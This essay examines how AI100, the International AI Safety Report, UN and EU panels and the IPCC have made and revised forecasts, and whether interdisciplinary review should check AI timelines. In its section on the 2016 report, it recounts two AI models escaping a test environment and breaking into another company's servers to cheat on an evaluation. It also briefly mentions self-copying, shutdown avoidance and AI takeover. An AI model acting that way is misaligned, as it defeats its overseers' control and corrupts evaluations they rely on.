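| 2021 | 17 | 8 | 9, including law, economics, political science, psychology and philosophy |
| 2026 | 12 | at least 6 | at least 1, who studies how people and machines affect each other |

Each panel produces a single joint text. The 2016 and 2021 panels published no votes, individual estimates or probabilities, so readers can't tell how much members disagreed or whether an economist ever changed a computer scientist's mind.

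### Checking the 2016 report

The 2016 panel, led by Peter Stone, described life in a typical North American city in 2030. Several statements in its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, are specific enough to check, at least roughly.

| What the 2016 panel expected | What has happened by late 2026 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace" | Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but people drive most cars | too fast |
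| Fully automated radiology would probably not arrive within 15 years | Physicians still make the final reading, often with AI's help | right so far |
| Home robots would stay limited to narrow uses | They have | right so far |
| AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term | Total employment has changed little | right so far |
| Machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future" | AI agents work alone for hours, sometimes toward aims nobody gave them | too vague to score |

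Driverless cars are the clear miss. The panel also repeated another report's prediction that people would widely adopt them by 2020.

The radiology forecast deserves more credit than it has received. The panel expected AI to help sort scans and double-check human readings, which is close to how radiologists use it now. In the same year, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five to ten years. This is AI100's best evidence that a group can be both more cautious than a famous individual and right. But the panel was not reviewing Hinton's forecast, and most of its members were computer scientists, so one can't credit the other disciplines with the result.

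The 2016 panel's statement about goals was meant to reassure readers that AI posed no imminent threat. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, without being told to, left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into another company's servers to cheat on an evaluation, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The panel's wording is loose enough that a defender could reply that cheating on a test is a short-term goal.

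### Why the 2021 panel expected too little

The Standing Committee gave the second panel a set of questions that future panels could answer again, so that later reports could be compared. It also asked the panel to reflect on what had changed since 2016, according to AI100.

According to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee set the panel's task in the summer of 2019. The report came out in September 2021. Between those dates, OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first showed many researchers how capable larger models could be.

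The second panel had more than twice as many members from outside computer science as the first. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics expert on the second panel, said the 2016 report had focused on technical progress and dealt only briefly with risks, according to ActuIA (2021). She called the greater concern about risks in the second report a key change. The new members probably contributed to this change, but AI had also spread into many more products by then, and a panel of computer scientists might also have put more emphasis on risks.

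The 2021 AI100 panel made few predictions with dates. It correctly judged that AI was far short of human-like intelligence. It also reviewed a list of challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy had posed in 1988. AI had fully or largely met some of them, such as a world-champion chess machine and a translating telephone, but the panel counted mathematical discovery among those still open. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. The panel's list of open challenges wasn't a forecast, so it couldn't be wrong about timing, but an official reading it in 2021 couldn't have learned from it how soon that might happen.

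### The 2026 panel's admission

The third panel's final takeaway was that AI had developed at an unprecedented pace and that few people, even five years ago, had predicted where it would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). At Stanford that month, Wooldridge returned to the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go (Stanford HAI, 2026, *AI100*). Scaling here means training the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, with ever more data and computing power.

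So the 2021 panel underestimated how fast the most important development would come, possibly because AI100 wrote its reports partly to counter hype about AI, as AIhub explains. People who are trying to correct exaggeration may miss a real acceleration. But superforecasters and AI researchers who answered surveys individually made the same error, so the panel may have just shared the common views of the time.

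The 2026 panel adds that if the pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much. This is sensible as a warning but odd as a forecast, because forecasters who expect to be surprised by fast progress should raise their forecasts now, until they are just as likely to be surprised by slow progress. If the panel meant that AI will again advance faster than most people expect, it could have said how much progress it expects.

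The panel's most specific view about future capabilities is that new, high-quality data for scaling is running short and computing for the best models costs too much. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The next panel could check this by comparing how much larger training runs and these other sources each contributed to progress up to 2031. AI could keep improving even if scaling slows, since more reasoning time can also improve results.

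The panel compared conflicting studies on jobs. Infobae reports that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Anthropic found no rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, although firms were hiring young people more slowly, and a Danish study found no effect on pay or hours. These findings are consistent if firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer beginners. A panel can help readers a lot by making such comparisons, without producing a forecast.

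The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 380-fold between one AI100 report and the next. There is no documented case of an AI100 panel changing a specific outside forecast. The 2026 panel came closest when it judged the earlier outlook too slow, but by then the events had already happened.

### The International AI Safety Report

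The group behind the *International AI Safety Report* publishes more often, so it had a better chance to correct itself in time. Governments backed this scientific report on general-purpose AI after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with about 100 experts contributing to each.

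A writing group drafts the text from existing research. Senior advisers and outside reviewers then comment on the drafts, as does a panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international organizations. Governments can criticize the text through their nominees, but the independent experts decide what it contains.

The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, who have very different expectations of AI. The report describes the range of expert views and tries to explain it, rather than averaging the views into a probability. For example, it reports that some experts find it implausible that people might lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention now. This preserves disagreements that an average would hide, but without numbers, nobody can later work out whose view was more accurate.

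The 2026 edition treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off because of shortages of inputs such as data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. This range is so wide that it can hardly turn out to be wrong, but it does give governments a reason to prepare for more than one future.

The middle path can be checked because the writers described the recent trend in numbers. They wrote that AI could reliably complete software tasks that take people about half an hour, and that this length was doubling about every seven months. Going from half an hour to three hours takes log₂ 6 = 2.6 doublings, or 18 months, so at that rate from late 2025, AI would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027. It reached three hours at an 80% success rate in April 2026, about a year early. The comparison is rough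 because METR's tasks had changed, but extending the trend again gave a date that was too late.

Bengio's group published two short "key updates" between editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on technical safeguards in November, because a yearly report could not keep up with events.

The other way is to add a note after the report is written. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note in which he called these results evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

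The note documents that the chair of an interdisciplinary panel revised their view toward faster progress. The revision proved right, since METR estimates that the doubling time since 2024 is about three months, less than half the long-run figure. But it is weak evidence for interdisciplinary review. A computer scientist wrote the note in response to one company's test results, so the economists and lawyers on the project don't seem to have caused the change. The note also didn't include a date or probability that anyone could score.

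### The UN and EU scientific panels

The United Nations General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. From more than 2,600 applicants, the Secretary-General recommended 40, including Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

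In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (2026) published a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks. The panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific. It documents where scientists agree and disagree, and aims to be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy. It plans to update the report during the year and to publish briefs on specific subjects as developments arise.

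That mandate allows the panel to review forecasts, since published timelines are part of the research it is supposed to assess. They are also among the questions experts disagree about most sharply. The panel could compare the definitions and past accuracy of competing forecasts without telling governments what to do. There is no documented case of it revising a technical forecast so far, though it has existed for less than a year.

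The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, provides for a scientific panel with a narrower job, which is to help enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission can appoint up to 60 experts through an open call, for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI providers. They can advise on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks, and can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model.

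These duties concern models that already exist, so the panel has no clear mandate to review forecasts of when AGI will arrive. There is no documented case of it revising a forecast. But it may have to judge forecasts indirectly, because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

How well such a threshold works depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance has kept halving every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier language models. It would have halved 3.5 times in the 28 months since the AI Act came into force in August 2024. A developer could then match a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations with about 9 × 10²³, far below the threshold. An expert who advises the Commission to keep or change the threshold is therefore judging this trend, even if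 the advice isn't called a forecast.

### The climate panel and the side of least drama

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has reviewed scientific projections since 1988, long enough to show which way such a body tends to err. It assesses published research in a cycle of roughly six or seven years. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the 2021 volume on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments, which its authors had to answer. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The IPCC gives certain words fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, whereas AI100 used "soon" without a fixed meaning.

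In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". The IPCC had underestimated at least some important effects of warming, even though critics often accuse climate scientists of alarmism. For example, sea level had been rising by about 3.3 millimeters a year since 1993, while the central projection in the IPCC's 2001 report was below 2 millimeters. Brysse and colleagues traced this tendency to values that normally serve science well, such as restraint, skepticism and moderation. Startling claims have to meet a higher standard of proof than dull ones.

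A simple model shows how this could bias a whole panel. Suppose scientists lose three times as much standing for each centimeter they predict too high as for each centimeter they predict too low. Their safest answer is the one they think has a 1/(1 + 3) = 25% chance of being too high. Someone who expects 60 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 20, would publish about 47. If every member faces the same pressure, neither averaging their answers nor review by colleagues under that pressure removes the bias.

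Later studies suggest that the errors don't all go one way. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, and 14 were after correction for differences between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued to grow as usual. The world has warmed more slowly, largely because emissions of some gases grew less than assumed.

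Matthew Burgess and colleagues likewise found in 2020 that the IPCC's baseline scenarios had projected too much growth in the economy and in carbon dioxide emissions. These findings are compatible with the argument about least drama if scientists are cautious about physical effects but err in the other direction about human behavior. But they count against using "least drama" as a rule for correcting every number a panel publishes.

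Unlike the AI panels, the IPCC has clearly revised some of its technical forecasts. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. That range left out a possible acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, which models could not yet represent. By 2013 research on ice sheets had improved, and the IPCC raised the range to 26 to 82 centimeters. The two ranges cover slightly different periods, but the upward revision looks right so far. From 2006 to 2018 the sea rose by about 3.7 millimeters a year, and that rate would have to fall by more than half for the total rise to be as low as 18 centimeters.

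The other famous revision made a forecast less dramatic. In 2007 the IPCC's volume on the effects of climate change described the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, or sooner, as very high. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the forecast in January 2010 after glaciologists objected. It was right to, because glaciers that large can't melt within a few decades.

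A reviewer had pointed out that the draft contradicted itself, because it had the glaciers disappearing by 2035 and also shrinking to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year, but the authors left the mistaken date in.

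## Which disputes over timelines does review fail to settle?

Many disputes over AI timelines involve no mistake as easy for a reviewer to catch as the glacier date. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organization with the same data, often reach very different dates. They identify three questions behind these differences: whether current methods are enough for general ability, whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress sharply, and how fast capable AI will change the economy. Forecasters call such a question a crux, because its answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Since Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, new evidence has changed some people's answers but hasn't settled any of the three questions.

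### Where the disputants stood in November 2026

On November 5, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several forecasters stated their views in the following weeks, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had changed his mind the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

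The *AI 2027* team's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and his forecast was around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In August 2026 the team's dates were only slightly earlier than before, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). By November the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

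Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no date in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast society changes.

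| Who | What they are forecasting | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* team | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that gives AI better than any expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
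| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Social change that lags behind capabilities | No date |

### Are current methods enough for general ability?

People who expect neural networks to keep improving as they get larger point out that the networks' errors fall along a predictable curve when companies train them with more data and computing power. This curve has held across several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for it to stop at any particular size. They also point to the range of work one model can do, from programming to medicine.

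Results in mathematics have strengthened their case since early 2026. Two years ago Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, had not connected ideas to make new discoveries. In 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours.

Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that language models have no working model of the world and can't plan. Companies may also run short of training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Some critics go further and doubt that current systems could invent the methods that would replace them. If those critics are right, people would have to make the next breakthrough.

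These critics can accept the results in mathematics, where companies can train models on checkable answers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. New theories are harder to check than proofs. Patel's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Earth-centered model they replaced. Astronomers needed judgment to see the theory's promise, and nobody knows how to turn that judgment into a training signal.

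Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly by having AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Amodei says models already carry skills over from the first kind of task to the second, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. But he too names tasks that can't be verified as one of his doubts about his own forecast, a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

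Both sides have reason to be careful with the latest result. Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark, and Patel concedes in *Grant Sanderson* that he was right. But models could barely solve high school competition problems in 2024, so a research paper rejected in 2026 is little evidence of what they will be able to do in 2028.

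More expertise doesn't settle disputes over timelines either. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at professional mathematicians' work very shortly. Many others expected AI to keep complementing mathematicians.

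Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and ask whether the gains extend to tasks unlike anything in training. Kapoor and colleagues have a more specific plan, which is to repeat their research test with better models. If reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper begin to accept the agents' papers as often as people's, the critics will lose their best current evidence. If scores on checkable tasks keep rising for several generations of models while reviewers keep rejecting the agents' papers, the critics' case will be much stronger.

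### Will AI that does AI research speed up progress sharply?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that current models can transform AI research even though they lack basic abilities to learn. This is mainly where he changed his mind. He still calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack those abilities.

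Patel's reason is that progress in AI research is easier to check than progress in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want new concepts and value a long list of settled conjectures less. An AI company wants changes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and it can measure both by experiment. Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, as a useful way to pass information across long texts before then, and one AI researcher Patel knows thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that tirelessly combined known ideas might find many such improvements.

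METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Since October 2025, the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

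The estimated acceleration depends on which models are included and how the data are analyzed. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further cautions from METR. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

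Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it would be compatible with a modest overall speedup. Suppose AI makes a share f of research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by

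1 / (1 − f + f/12)

Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI implies that AI speeds up about 45% of the work. Even if AI did that 45% instantly, the speedup would rise only to 1.8-fold.

People who expect lasting bottlenecks think something like this will continue, because new ideas may get harder to find, or progress may depend on hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up. On this view, AI could fully automate research a decade or more before it becomes far better than people at nearly everything. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace of progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about that.

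Whether the speedup keeps growing therefore matters more than how much of the work AI does. If the speedup stays near 1.7 through several generations of better models, the bottleneck view becomes much more plausible. If it passes 3 while staff numbers and computing power grow no faster than before, that view becomes hard to defend.

### How fast will capable AI change the economy?

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the case for slow change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganization of firms to delay even excellent technology.

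The opposite view is that past technologies are a poor guide because they couldn't help with their own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI might learn how a particular firm works, redesign its processes and train on the job. Firms and countries that waited would fall behind their competitors.

In medicine, an optimist may expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly, and a skeptic may reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds a drug. Kapoor and colleagues accept the skeptic's point but ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for example by allowing more testing by computer simulation. The delay then depends partly on a political choice, which no one can predict by studying AI.

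In late 2026, AI revenue is soaring while national growth remains ordinary, which still fits both views. One explanation is what economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a month, and it assigns ten of them to reorganize the business around AI for two years. Output falls to 90 units a month, so measured productivity drops by 10% for those two years, whether the reorganization later doubles output or achieves nothing.

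Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption data can settle this dispute. It would be more informative to measure how quickly firms hand over a whole job once AI can do all of it reliably and cheaply. If they do so within a year or two in lightly regulated fields such as software, electrification is a bad comparison for those fields, though medicine and construction might still take decades. Nobody can observe how a much more capable AI would deal with the obstacles to adoption until one exists.

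### An attempt to find the decisive questions

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change the minds of 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The project, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was not about when AI will reach a given level. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the 11 domain experts in the concerned group.

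The participants read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

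The participants also searched for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

An example shows why even a good question may do little to narrow a disagreement over timelines. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 20%. They agree that AI has a 75% chance of passing a hard test by 2028 if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 50% chance if it isn't.

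| Result | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| AI passes | 86% | 27% | 58 points |
| AI fails | 67% | 11% | 56 points |

Two forecasters who disagree about timelines can both learn from a test and still disagree, because the result moves their estimates in the same direction. To bring them together, they need a result that is very likely if timelines are short and very unlikely if they are long, or the reverse. If one forecaster put the chance of short timelines at 80% and the other at 20%, they would start 60 points apart. If an AI system had a 95% chance of passing the test under short timelines and a 10% chance under long ones, the gap would shrink to 27 points after a pass and 17 after a failure. Few near-term events differ that much in likelihood between short and long timelines.

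The project's two groups gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected it in 2450. A survey covering only the first milestone would have missed this 405-year difference.

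The institute also found that progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for risk. They may be stronger cruxes for timelines, because they are more directly relevant to those forecasts. The 22 participants were chosen for their strong disagreement, so their results can't show how far a more typical panel would converge.

### What better questions can narrow

Some of the disagreement between forecasters disappears when they answer the same question. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people are forecasting different milestones. Kokotajlo's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 look 13 years apart, but Kokotajlo's date is for superintelligence and Erdil's is for full automation. Someone who gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 would move to 50% after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if the explosion is coming as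 if it isn't. Moving a skeptic in the institute's project from 0.12% to 20% would take much stronger evidence, about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

"Takeoff", the term for the speed of progress after human-level AI, causes similar confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far more than any of the economists in earlier surveys expected. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense can also begin soon. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

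Direct talks between opponents have helped clarify these disputes. In November 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan and members of the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon, that strong AGI may still not arrive this decade, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. The statement didn't bring their timelines closer, but it showed that much of their apparent dispute about AI's effects was about when, or whether, strong AGI will arrive.

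Access to private evidence could narrow the second dispute, over AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone show a jump with Claude Mythos but otherwise no clear change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes unreleased Anthropic models. An outsider who saw no acceleration in October may therefore have reasoned well from the public data.

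Company statements are a poor substitute for access to internal information. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private report said that a factor above two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

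Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said the company withheld the details partly because they are commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A few trusted reviewers could see the data without publishing it, as METR's staff did. But METR had doubts about how to interpret the data even with full access.

### What only events can settle

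Forecasters also start from different comparison cases, and no definition or data set can settle which to choose. In the institute's project, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Economists make the same kind of choice when they compare AI with electrification, as do technologists when they compare AI research with the past year of mathematics. Each comparison fits some of the facts, but AI differs from all of these cases.

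Forecasters with these differences can still give similar numbers. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, up from 36 in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But panelists disagreed deeply in their written reasons. Some saw a bubble in data center construction, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue dramatically. Panelists who agreed about 2030 could therefore still have opposite expectations for later years.

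In the institute's project, one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers is reasonable if they have studied the evidence separately, but a group whose members all wait for one another will be slow to react.

The remaining difficulty is that answers may come too late. The institute chose questions that resolve by 2030, while *AI 2027* predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, many of the answers will come after the event they were meant to warn about. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about governments that plan to adjust as evidence comes in. Some forecasts can be checked sooner. For example, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But success at those tasks would be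 weak evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an explosion is before 2029, and even the outcome would not fully decide between them. Erdil gives an 80% chance that none will happen, and Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. If none happens, the result will favor Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. If one does, it will favor Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1, but a government that had waited for it would have no time left to prepare.

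## Should interdisciplinary panels review AI forecasts, and how?

Governments have to plan before events settle these disputes, so they will use AI forecasts whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Outside review is a good way to find conflicts of interest, faulty models and economic factors the forecasters left out. The case for letting a panel replace a forecaster's probability with its own is much weaker, because a mistaken replacement can do more harm than the error the panel hoped to correct.

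### Why forecasts need checking

Some forecasters work or have worked at AI companies, and many of the rest depend on the same few funders. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. The field is so small that two people whose forecasts the RAND team assesses, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, gave feedback on the team's report. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, also gave feedback, so it came from more than one side.

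Cotra's biological anchors model drew thoughtful criticism, but outsiders have rarely tried to systematically reproduce the results of influential models like it, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. titotal did much of this for the *AI 2027* model and found serious faults, which suggests that less closely examined models have faults too. Sarma and colleagues also think computer scientists are poorly equipped to predict how a technology spreads through an economy, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists supports this view.

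Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind that pace. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer, or provoke regulation that delays it, while a forecast that it is far off may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

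Forecasts can influence when AGI arrives, which makes it hard to judge whether a review helped. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and arrives 0.4 years sooner for each year the accepted forecast falls before 2040. If everyone accepts a forecast of 2030, AGI arrives in 2036 and the forecast misses by six years. If a panel persuades everyone to accept 2038 instead, AGI arrives in about 2039. The panel's date is then off by only about one year, but the review has also increased the original forecast's error from six years to about nine.

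### The FrontierMath funding

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that was the subject of several forecasts described earlier, shows how an undisclosed interest can affect the evidence forecasters use. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this, and received it only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the jump in the FrontierMath score.

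Epoch AI disclosed the funding that day, but not that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then drew attention to what contributors had not known. On January 23, 2025, Epoch AI explained the arrangement and admitted that it should have been more open. It was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so it could test models independently.

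None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but forecasters relying on the score could not rule it out. The AI Digest survey, in which people raised their FrontierMath forecasts after the o3 announcement, closed three days before Epoch AI's explanation, so those respondents used the result without knowing who owned the test.

An accountant or lawyer with no knowledge of mathematics could have asked who paid for the benchmark and who had the answers. This is a good reason to check routinely for conflicts of interest, but a weaker reason to set up a panel, because people exposed the problem in a blog post.

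### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test influential forecasting models. The teams would rebuild a model such as Cotra's from its description, change its inputs one at a time, and look for plausible futures in which its predictions fail. Other researchers would build competing models with a different structure, because models that share an assumption can produce similar forecasts that are all wrong. Sarma and colleagues also propose maintaining a public comparison of each model's assumptions. Universities, governments, civil society and international bodies would share this work so that it did not depend on one institution.

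Economists and organizational researchers would help model how AI spreads. Reviewers would not have to agree, but they would have to identify whether they disagree about facts, theories or values, because each kind of disagreement needs a different response. For example, more data may settle a dispute about facts, but a dispute about values should be left to the decision-makers.

The recommendations for testing models have good support from titotal's critique. The case for adding disciplines is more speculative. Sarma and colleagues argue that newcomers from other fields could reveal blind spots, but they cite no experiment in which adding them made AI forecasts more accurate. They concede that if AGI comes within a few years, most of their proposals will come too late to help.

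The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of that report. The human team found errors in the drafts, including wrong dates, misattributed quotations, references to papers that did not exist, and claims stated more confidently than in their sources. Each coauthor then checked every reference.

The team noticed no consistent bias in the models' errors. However, the report recommends independence from AI companies, and models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted it. Checking references would catch an invented paper, but it might not reveal that all three models had left out the same good argument.

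### Objections to a panel

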